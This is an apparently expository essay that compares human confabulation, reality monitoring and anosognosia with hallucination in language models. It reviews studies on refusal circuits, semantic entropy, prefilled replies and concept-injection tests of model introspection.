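Triviño and colleagues doubt that a destroyed checking process could recover in three weeks. They suggest that the process survives in confabulating patients but isn't triggered. Normally, conflict between competing memories prompts a deliberate search, but in these patients one memory wins too easily. This is plausible, but the treatment trained attention, retrieval and self-checking together, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

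### A default refusal in language models

A language model also has to respond to a question with either an answer or "I don't know". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where this happens, mainly in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

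The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Some patterns were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of name. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name pattern, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name pattern. The same happened with the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" and an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

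To find out whether the patterns affected behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names:

new state = old state + α × (direction of the pattern)

Strengthening the unknown-name pattern in the 2-billion-parameter model made it refuse almost every time, and removing that pattern from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name pattern changed the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The interventions were very strong, with an added vector about twice as large as the state itself, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

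The autoencoder had learned its patterns from the pretrained model, before that model was trained as an assistant. This suggests that pretraining had already created a signal for familiar names and that post-training connected it to refusal. The unknown-name pattern also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, which made it harder for them to retrieve facts about it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a more detailed circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Patterns associated with being unable to answer were active by default whenever the text took the form of a conversation with an assistant. A familiar name activated other patterns, which suppressed the refusal. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it generated an apology stating that it had no record of him. When the researchers artificially strengthened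 the known-name patterns, it gave a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess.

The circuit can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-name patterns were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer. Karpathy's name was evidently familiar enough to activate these patterns, even though Haiku had not learned which papers he wrote. The same explanation might apply to the false dissertation titles, because Adam Kalai is well known in his field and his dissertation isn't. However, nobody has traced that error inside the three chatbots.

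Anthropic's researchers warned that their circuit captures only part of the process. For example, strengthening the unknown-name patterns was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) identifies a direction that perfectly separates questions about real and invented entities, but that direction makes the words of a refusal *less* likely. When the question was about the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the strongest tendency at that point in the model was to repeat the name. A model can therefore contain a reliable sign that a name is fake without using it to decline the question.

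Models also differ in how readily they refuse. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on people of varying fame. Some mostly declined to answer questions about obscure people, while others always produced a confident biography.

### How far the two gates resemble each other

The closest parallel is that familiarity can mislead both patients and models when a question asks for something more specific. In Schnider's second run, patients are asked whether they have seen a picture in that run, and they accept it because they saw it in the first. Haiku is asked about Karpathy's papers and answers because it recognizes him.

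But Schnider's filter evaluates a memory that the brain has already begun to retrieve, whereas the known-name circuit responds to a name in the question, before the model has produced an answer. Their defaults also differ. The brain uses a memory unless the filter sends a signal to exclude it, while Haiku refuses to answer unless a signal permits it.

This circuit has no counterpart to Hirstein's second stage, which rejects a false claim after the brain has produced it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) argues that models lack this stage, so they have nothing at the point of output to classify how well supported the text is, and they go wrong when they let a poorly supported continuation through as an answer. That is too strong as a general claim, because reasoning models can revise a draft before answering, but it fits Haiku's one-step answer about Karpathy better.

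Anthropic's researchers reasoned that pretraining makes guessing natural and later training discourages it, so something in the finished model must suppress guesses. That reasoning led them to the circuit, and the clinical theories played no part. It is the statistical account plus a search for its mechanism. The finding fills a gap in that account, which can't show the step at which a particular answer goes wrong.

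Researchers could test whether familiarity with a name switches off refusal by asking models about facts that appear equally rarely in training text, some about famous people and some about obscure ones. If familiarity has this effect, models should invent more answers about the famous people. If only the frequency of the facts matters, they should invent answers equally often about both groups.

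### Two technical meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers have given "confabulation" at least two technical definitions for language models. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

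They detect such errors with semantic entropy. Their software samples ten answers and groups two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, reached 0.69. Semantic entropy can fail when the software groups answers by meaning incorrectly. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation excludes false answers that a model gives every time.

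Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define the word almost the other way round. They ask each question in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and five sampling settings, and then classify the wrong answers:

- It is a *semantic illusion* if the model answers correctly under at least one of these conditions. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People say "two", although they know it was Noah.
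- It is *expressed uncertainty* if the model never answers correctly but admits doubt at least once.
- It is a *confabulation* if the model is wrong and shows no doubt under every condition.

The same error can therefore have different names:

| Error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right in one sample and wrong in the next, as with sotorasib | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
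| A different wrong birthday each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same misconception in every wording and sample | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Kim and colleagues treat a correct answer as a sign that the model has access to the fact, but it could also be luck. Their 30 wordings, three instructions and five settings give the model 450 attempts. A model that picked birthdays at random would have about a 71% chance of hitting the right one at least once, and its error would count as a semantic illusion. Luck probably doesn't explain most of their cases, since in the typical semantic illusion the model answered correctly for 13% to 17% of wordings. Luck could matter for questions with few plausible answers.

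### Re-testing 14 methods

Kim and colleagues used their categories to re-test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They put trivia and other factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When they told the models only to answer, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations and 62% were semantic illusions. When they also told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

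A single "I don't know" under any condition moves a question into the uncertain category, even if the model answered the original question with full confidence. The result therefore does not show that the extra instruction removed nearly all the confident falsehoods.

The results for methods based on uncertainty were:

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
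| Missed by detectors, answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, answer-only instructions | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The clearest finding is that methods using only what the model already has can often correct a semantic illusion but hardly ever a confabulation. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. The model's internal signals detected confabulations better than its stated confidence did, which makes sense because a confabulation, by this definition, expresses no doubt.

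The detection results are weaker. Miss rates varied by more than 20 percentage points between methods, and the 50% figure covers only the few confabulations that remained after the extra instruction. Kim and colleagues also criticize detectors for flagging expressed uncertainty more often than hallucinations. But when "I don't know" was allowed, most answers classed as expressed uncertainty were confident when the model answered the original question, so detectors were correct to flag them.

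### Which meaning fits patients?

Kim and colleagues chose "confabulation" because they take the clinical term to mean an error caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge, but the clinical evidence suggests a different cause. Some amnesic patients lack the knowledge too, but admit it instead of confabulating. The patients in Granada gave almost twice as many correct answers after treatment, although their learning did not clearly improve. Many of their errors were closer to semantic illusions, in which the right answer is available but the person gives a wrong one.

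Permission to abstain also affects patients and models differently. The therapist in Granada accepted "no answer" from the start, and patients still confabulated about 30 times per test. When Kim and colleagues added a single instruction, the models they tested output an admission of uncertainty on most of the questions that had produced only confident errors.

Farquhar and colleagues' definition fits provoked confabulation better than Kim and colleagues' does. It makes the lack of grounds central, as Hirstein and Bortolotti do, and it allows for an occasional correct answer. Hirstein's patient is still confabulating under this definition when he eventually guesses the right weekday, but under Kim and colleagues' test his errors would count as illusions. Neither definition fits spontaneous confabulation well. The psychiatrist's belief that she had patients to see was persistent, which rules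 out Farquhar and colleagues' definition, and it came from knowledge she had, which conflicts with the reasoning behind Kim and colleagues'.

### The claim of a formal identity

Borrill (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, writing that the parallel between model hallucination and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome "is not metaphorical—it is formal". In his view, both patients and models commit to each step and move on without checking whether the result is right. Patients fill gaps with whatever fits their expectations, and models add one token after another.

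A formal identity, or isomorphism, matches the parts of one system to those of another and preserves the relations between them. Borrill offers a five-row table, but no patient data or proof. The last row even gives different root causes, damage to the hippocampus in patients and an architecture without reflection in models.

The row on patients conflicts with the anatomical evidence. If hippocampal damage caused confabulation, all amnesic patients with that damage should confabulate, and patients with an intact hippocampus shouldn't. But Schnider reports that the hippocampus is often undamaged in patients who confuse reality.

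Borrill also holds that neither system can recognize its own fabrications, so an outside observer always has to find them. But patients in Granada produced far fewer confabulations on a test without feedback, and they expressed little certainty about the rest. Farquhar and colleagues detect many false answers using only the model's other answers. Neither signal is reliable enough to replace checking the facts, but both contradict the claim that the systems hold no information about which of their answers are false.

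Borrill's explanation for models has a similar flaw. He attributes hallucination to token-by-token generation, not training. But Haiku generates both its refusal about Michael Batkin and its false answer about Karpathy token by token, so this procedure can't explain why only one of them is false. Borrill also finds the same pattern in email and file-sharing services, where deleted messages reappear because the clocks on two devices differ. A description that also covers these services leaves out most of what is distinctive about Korsakoff's syndrome.

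It leaves out personal memory and time, among other things. A patient with spontaneous confabulation confuses the past with the present, but a language model has no personal past to confuse with it, and the false titles for Kalai's dissertation were not memories of the chatbots' own experiences. The nearest equivalent in a model is out-of-date information, such as naming a former prime minister as the current one because the training text ended before the election. A developer can often prevent that error by putting today's date and a recent news report into the context. By contrast, the psychiatrist still left to see her patients, even though the hospital, the staff and her own therapy sessions were evidence of where she was.

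## Telling one's own output from outside information

The psychiatrist who kept leaving to see her patients was acting on real memories that were out of date. People can also mistake something they imagined for something they saw or heard. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to judge whether information came from outside or from oneself. A language model might seem to need this ability even more than people do, because everything it writes becomes part of its next input.

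### How people separate perception from imagination

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people have to work out where a memory came from, because memories aren't labeled by source. *Reality Monitoring* describes the cues people use. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of cognitive operations, such as the effort of reasoning something out. Someone who remembers how a news story sounded but not how it looked will probably conclude that she heard it on the radio.

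Mistakes occur when an imagined event has the features of a real one. Someone who rehearses a difficult phone call in vivid detail may later remember having made it.

Researchers have tested this kind of judgement in people with schizophrenia who hear voices. In the task that *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations* describes, patients listen to eight words and imagine hearing eight others. They then go through a list of those 16 words and eight new ones, and label each word "heard", "imagined" or "new". For the words a patient recognizes as old, the score is an average:

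accuracy = ½ × (share of imagined words called "imagined" + share of heard words called "heard")

A patient who called every old word "heard" would score 50%, no better than guessing.

People also have to distinguish perception from imagination while an experience is happening. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, propose that the brain adds the two signals together and judges the result by its strength:

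judge it real if (perceived signal + imagined signal) > reality threshold

Imagined signals are usually too weak to cross the threshold alone. To test this, Dijkstra and Fleming asked 272 people to imagine a striped pattern while looking at flickering noise. On the last trial, without warning, a faint real pattern gradually appeared. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that a real pattern may appear start looking for it. When the real stripes had the same orientation as the imagined ones, 41% of participants judged the pattern real, compared with 25% when the stripes were perpendicular. In a second experiment with 339 people, no real pattern appeared. Those who wrongly thought they had seen one reported more vivid imagery than the others.

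According to this theory, a person could hear a voice because her inner speech is unusually strong or because her threshold is too low. But strength can't be the only cue. *Imagery* points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often move a mental image at will, unlike a real object.

Another theory relies on intention. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict the sensations that will follow. It then dampens the sensations that match:

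unexplained sensation = sensation − prediction from the command

When someone speaks, her brain's prediction of the sound accounts for most of what she hears, so she experiences the voice as her own. If the same mechanism applies to inner speech, a missing or faulty prediction would leave her own words unexplained, and she might attribute them to someone else.

Dijkstra and Fleming's results count against this theory for visual imagery. If the intention to imagine stripes cancelled out matching signals, people would have judged the matching pattern real less often. But the experiment did not involve speech, so the theory could still be right about voices.

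### A model's output becomes its input

Kulveit and colleagues counted a model's own tokens as minimal feedback. These tokens have the same form in the context as tokens the user typed. If people confuse imagination with perception because both use the same processes, we would expect models to confuse their own text with the user's.

However, chat software gives models information that people lack, because it begins each turn with a marker that identifies the turn as the user's or the model's. A model that made full use of these markers would not need to infer the source from detail or strength.

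The markers can also be wrong, because developers can write text into the model's turn (called prefilling), and the model then continues as if the text were its own. A model could therefore fail at reality monitoring by ignoring a correct marker or by accepting a false one.

### The word-pair test

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted the human word task for six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. The others were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

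In each trial, the model received either a complete pair of related words or one word and a blank. It had to repeat the second word if there was one and otherwise supply its own. It then had to classify the second word as "external" or "internal" and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

When the question came immediately, all six models identified their own words with 100% accuracy. This was easy because the blank was still in the recent text. A model that labeled every word as its own would also get a perfect score on these trials, and some models did tend to do this. When the steps came in separate messages, the smallest Gemma model correctly identified only 48% of the supplied words, while Llama 3.3 identified them all.

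Some errors began before the model was asked where a word came from. When all the steps came in one message, the smallest Gemma model wrote something else in place of 63% of the words it was supposed to repeat. If it then called the replacement "internal", the researchers counted this as a mistake, although the model had produced that word itself.

In the second experiment, each model completed 10 or 20 pairs before any source questions. The researchers then showed it the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from. In half of the runs, they told the model after each answer whether it was right. Across 72,000 judgements, the averages were:

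| After a delay | Own words correct | Supplied words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38% | 76% | 57% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% | 57% |

The models called 76% of supplied words "external", but without feedback they also called 62% of their own words "external". The 76% is therefore weak evidence that they remembered which words were supplied, because they mostly favoured that answer whatever the source. One of the larger Gemma models was wrong about all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback removed the preference for "external" on average but did not make the models more accurate overall.

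To separate ability from preference, Ranjan and colleagues calculated a standard measure called d′:

d′ = *z*(share of own words called "internal") − *z*(share of supplied words called "internal")

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that can't tell the two kinds of word apart has a d′ of zero, even if it favors one answer. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 reached 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 2 would be right about 84% of the time.

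With feedback and 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 improved to about 2.3, but the smallest Gemma model fell to −0.95, meaning it tended to give the wrong answer. After the delay, the models' confidence ratings were on average no higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so they were little help in spotting errors.

### Is this the human error?

People made a similar mistake in an earlier study with the same word lists. They often said they had perceived words they had only imagined, which psychologists call an externalizing bias. The new experiments had no human participants, and the human study had a different design, so only the direction of the bias can be compared.

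The causes are less alike. In people, closely related words produce more false memories. A word such as "sleep" comes to mind so easily after "bed" and "tired" that people remember little of the effort of producing it and conclude that they heard it. The models answered slightly more accurately when the pairs were closely related, though Ranjan and colleagues consider the effect negligible.

They nevertheless interpret the advantage for supplied words as support for Johnson and Raye's theory, arguing that outside information carries richer features. But richer features should help a model distinguish supplied words from its own, which would raise d′. Since d′ was near zero for most of the models, a tendency to answer "external" explains the result better.

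The delay also differs from a delay in human memory because the earlier part of the conversation, including the blanks the model had filled in, was still in the context. A person with the transcript in front of her would get every answer right. However, the researchers kept the default context length of the software that ran the models, so the earliest pairs could have dropped out if a long conversation exceeded it. Unless that happened, the models failed to use information they had, as they did in Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists.

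All six models are small by current standards, so we can't extend their results to the leading commercial models. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how many parameters a model uses at once, because Llama 4 did no better than much smaller models. But only Llama 3.3 performed well, so the explanation could equally be something about how Meta trained it.

### Putting a word in a model's mouth

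Anthropic has tested what happens when the marker is false. In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) changed a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern during a different task inserts the concept without changing the text.

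Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence unrelated to bread and asked what word came to mind, but wrote "bread" himself as the model's reply. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or if it was an accident. The model normally answered that it was an accident.

He then repeated the exchange but inserted the bread pattern while the model processed the sentence, before the word appeared. The model now tended to accept "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

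Lindsey ran the test on 50 combinations of sentences and words, with two controls. Inserting a concept unrelated to the word did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone wasn't enough. Inserting the matching concept after the word, during the follow-up question, did not have the same effect either, so the concept had to be present beforehand.

The visible text was identical each time, so the model's answer can't have depended on the text alone. It also depended on the model's earlier activations, which don't appear in the transcript. This is the closest parallel in a language model to the copy of a motor command, since in both cases a word counts as one's own if it matches a trace of the internal activity that preceded it.

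However, the trace may not be an intention. The model could have worked out which word the sentence would bring to mind only when Lindsey asked the follow-up question. The inserted pattern had altered its stored representation of the sentence, so "bread" would seem a natural answer even if the model kept no record of a plan to say it. Lindsey regards the two explanations as ends of a spectrum, and his experiment doesn't establish where on it the model falls.

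Models can sometimes recognize inserted text without researchers altering their activations. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of inserted messages that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms.

An inserted message of that kind is also unlikely given the model's usual answers, and a model might reject it for that reason alone. If so, models should readily accept inserted words that they would probably have produced anyway. If a model instead had a record of what it had been about to write, it could reject some of those words too.

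### Detecting that something is wrong

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, they never reported detecting anything. They also reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, so they had not inferred the insertion from their own answers.

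Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an inserted concept with the text they are given. He inserted a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the Claude models he tested did both well above chance, so the concept did not simply overwrite the text. However, the instructions specified which kind of information to report, so the model did not have to decide where a concept had come from.

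Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an insertion in up to 54% of coherent answers, depending on where in the model the researchers inserted the concept, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time. "Apple" made up 75% of its wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

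If the models could identify the inserted concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify what it is. In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers wrote the concept's name into the model's previous turn, and correct naming improved more than detection did.

Some of the apparent detection came from a tendency to answer yes. In many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a *different* model had received an inserted thought. In one layer where its reports about itself were more reliable, it still said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported detecting inserted thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

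*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models could tell where an unusual concept had come from. In some trials the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations, and in others they only told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often reported the prompted obsession as an inserted thought. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

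These two models therefore seem to respond to anything unusual enough, whatever its source. Dijkstra and Fleming's threshold is somewhat similar, since it applies to the combined strength of outside and inside signals. But in people a strong signal makes an experience seem real, while in the models an unusual signal leads to a report of interference.

### Signals that don't reach the output

A model's answers can also understate the information inside it. In the ICML paper *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model early in a conversation. They stopped inserting the concepts before asking about them, so the model had to rely on what remained in its stored representations of the earlier text.

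An insertion raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the researchers calculated what the model would have answered from its intermediate layers, the probability of "yes" after an insertion came close to 100% near layer 60 of 64. The signal then weakened sharply in the last two or three layers.

Adding a document that explained how a model might detect such changes raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9% when a concept had been inserted, but only to 0.8% when none had. The model could also pick some inserted concepts from a list of nine. It was right almost every time for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread".

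The result depends heavily on the wording and the model. Falsely telling the Qwen model that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as describing the real intervention, which suggests that the model could not identify the intervention. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38% instead of raising it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept that picking a concept from a list may show only that the concept's effects persist, not that the model recognizes them as an intrusion.

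Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection of inserted concepts to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B. By default, the model answers that nothing has been inserted. An inserted concept activates patterns in earlier layers, which suppress the patterns in later layers that produce the default "no". Different parts of Gemma identify which concept was inserted. The detection circuit resembles one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name suppresses a default refusal.

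The ability came from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an insertion about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on examples of good answers alone did not produce it.

Post-training may also hide some of the ability it creates. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma, detection of inserted thoughts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may also suppress its reports of inserted ones. This suppression might explain why the signal weakens in the last layers of the Qwen model, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested that explanation.

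### An unreliable ability that works differently

Models can sometimes recognize their own output, but they do so unreliably and the process seems to differ from reality monitoring in people. A model can most easily identify who wrote a passage by checking the labels in the conversation, which a person relying on memory can't do. If the label is false, a model can still use the improbability of the text and traces of its earlier activations. None of these experiments shows a model comparing sensory detail with signs of mental effort, as Johnson and Raye suggest people do.

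The prediction that models would confuse their own output with outside information was partly right. Most of the small models did so after a delay. But input and output also take the same form in Llama 3.3, which did much better, so that shared form can't fully explain the confusion.

Source confusion also explains less about model hallucination than about hearing voices. A person who takes her inner speech for someone else's voice is wrong about where the words came from. When a chatbot invents a dissertation title, the title appears in the chatbot's own turn, so its source is labelled correctly. The model could identify the title as its own output and still have no evidence that it was false.

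Confusion could do more harm later in the conversation if the model treated its invented title as information from the user. Researchers could test for this by putting the same false title in the user's turn in one conversation and in the model's turn in another, then asking for a summary of the dissertation. A model that tracks the source and gives less weight to its own unsupported claims should question the title more often when it appears in the model's own turn. The statistical account doesn't predict this caution unless training has rewarded it, because a title about boosting makes a description of boosting probable whoever wrote the title.

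## Anosognosia: being unaware of one's own deficit

When a chatbot invents a dissertation title, nothing in the wording shows that the title is a guess. People often say that a language model doesn't know what it doesn't know. Neurologists say something similar about patients with anosognosia, who have lost an ability through brain damage and are unaware of the loss. The best-studied form is unawareness of hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body, usually after a stroke.

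### Patients who say they have moved

In 1942, the neurologist Josef Gerstmann described a typical patient with a paralysed left arm. When a doctor asks him to raise both arms, he raises the right one and insists that the left went up too. When asked to raise only the left, he may raise the right or do nothing, and still be convinced that he has obeyed. *Space-related confabulations after right hemisphere damage* (Bartolomeo, de Vito and Seidel Malkinson, 2017) quotes this description and also cites a study of 11 patients with weakness or paralysis of the left arm. Five claimed to have moved the arm whether they were asked to move that arm or both, and two more claimed it only when asked to move both.

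Anosognosia is much more common after damage to the right hemisphere, which controls the left side of the body. Bartolomeo and colleagues give rates of 54% after right-hemisphere damage and 9% after left. Part of the gap may come from the testing, because left-hemisphere strokes often impair speech and doctors diagnose anosognosia mainly by interview. Anosognosia also tends to fade. In another study that Bartolomeo and colleagues cite, 32% of patients had it three days after the stroke, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) gives a rate of 20–30% after a right-hemisphere stroke. Patients with anosognosia spend longer in rehabilitation, take less part in therapy and fall more often.

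Some patients seem to be more aware of their deficit than their answers suggest. The neurologist Laurent Cohen asked one woman whether she could move her left limbs, and she said yes. When he asked her to move them, she burst into tears.

### Competing explanations

Failed-comparison theories place the fault in the control of movement. The brain normally compares its prediction of how a movement will feel with the sensations that arrive. If a stroke damages this comparison, nothing corrects the prediction, and the patient experiences a movement that didn't happen. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) reviews the experiments on this idea. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment described in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021). Patients felt the paralysed arm move when they planned to move it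 themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move it.

A failed comparison can explain a false experience of movement that lasts a few seconds, but not why patients still believe days later that they can move the arm, even after falling over and hearing the diagnosis from their doctors and families. Two-factor theories therefore add a second fault, in the processes that evaluate beliefs, which stops patients from rejecting the false impression that they moved. Hirstein's account of confabulation has the same two-part structure. To support the idea of a fault that extends beyond movement, Kirsch and colleagues cite a finding that patients with anosognosia were overconfident and inflexible in a verbal task.

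A third theory treats anosognosia as motivated denial. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives what the patients had been like before the stroke, and found that those with anosognosia had relied on denial more often than other patients had. But losing the use of the right arm is at least as distressing as losing the use of the left, so denial alone can't explain why the condition mostly follows damage to one hemisphere. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) induced positive and negative emotions in patients, and the negative emotions improved awareness. If unawareness protected patients from distress, we might expect the opposite.

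The neuropsychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues propose a predictive processing account in which the patient has a strong prior that both arms work, and the stroke reduces the precision of the evidence against it. On this view, anosognosia doesn't require two separate impairments. Many patients also have neglect, a failure to attend to the left side of space, which makes prediction errors on that side especially imprecise. Patients' beliefs therefore change very little, even when the arm fails to move in front of them.

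### Noticing a failure without learning from it

Kirsch, Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this account with 26 patients paralysed on the left side, 11 of whom had anosognosia. Each patient rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves. They tried it for up to a minute, rated how well they had done and then rated their ability again. They did this once with the objects on their left and once with them on their right. None of the patients could do any of the tasks.

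Before trying, the patients with anosognosia rated their ability much higher than the other patients rated theirs. After trying, most of them admitted that they had failed, whichever side the objects were on. When they rated their ability again, their estimates stayed close to what they had just observed for objects on the right, but rose again for objects on the left.

The researchers compared these final ratings with a formula like the one for locating a sound:

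new belief = old belief + weight × (rated performance − old belief)

In one version, the weight came from the patient's confidence in each rating. In the other, it was 1/(1 + ν), where ν increased with the severity of the patient's neglect. Suppose a patient rates her ability at 8 and then her performance at 2. If she is equally confident in both ratings, the first version gives a weight of one half and predicts a new estimate of 5. The neglect version predicts 2 if ν is 0 and 6.5 if ν is 3. For objects on the left, the neglect version predicted the patients' answers more accurately.

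This supports the idea that imprecise evidence slows the revision of beliefs, although 11 patients are too few to establish the formula. The researchers had also expected neglect to stop patients from noticing their failures on the left, but it didn't. The result is also hard to explain with a pure failed-comparison theory, since most patients noticed the failure and some still overestimated what they could do next.

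Bartolomeo and colleagues describe a similar gap in a 75-year-old woman. Five years after her stroke she no longer denied her paralysis, but when she imagined her life two years ahead, she saw herself walking in a forest with her husband. They accept that ordinary optimism could also explain this.

### Seeing oneself on video

In 2009 Fotopoulou, Rudd, Holmes and Kopelman showed a recent stroke patient with severe anosognosia a video replay of the patient's own performance. Awareness of the paralysis returned at once and lasted. Unlike ordinary experience, the video shows the body from outside and after the event. The patient isn't trying to move the arm while watching, so the brain has no prediction of movement to conflict with what the patient sees.

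The follow-ups were encouraging but less dramatic. *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2015) reports on two more patients with severe anosognosia, one soon after a stroke and one long after, who both became more aware after watching themselves. Allum and colleagues (2024) describe a patient who also improved dramatically but later relapsed. Four patients with long-standing anosognosia became more aware after using a related method, in which they attempted actions, failed and analysed their errors with a therapist.

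Kim, Park and Kim consider video and error-based training promising, but the three video studies covered only four patients. Because anosognosia often fades in the first weeks after a stroke, gradual improvement during that time is weak evidence that a treatment works. An immediate change after a video is harder to attribute to natural recovery.

### No signal, or a signal without effect?

The claim that a model doesn't know what it doesn't know can mean two things. The model may have no internal signal that distinguishes its guesses from its knowledge, in which case developers have to bring in outside evidence, such as search results. Or it may have a signal that influences the answer too little, which further training could correct.

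Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, defend a strong form of the first claim, writing that language models "lack metacognition entirely", where metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. They argue that models have no internal monitor for uncertainty, so "I'm not sure" is just another string of words. They add that people can withhold judgment, whereas a model must predict. But a model can withhold an answer by generating "I don't know", and the known-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku links some of these refusals to a signal inside the model.

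*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the experimental work and reaches a more mixed conclusion. It separates calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

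One measure of sensitivity builds on d′, which Ranjan and colleagues used to test whether models could identify their own words:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

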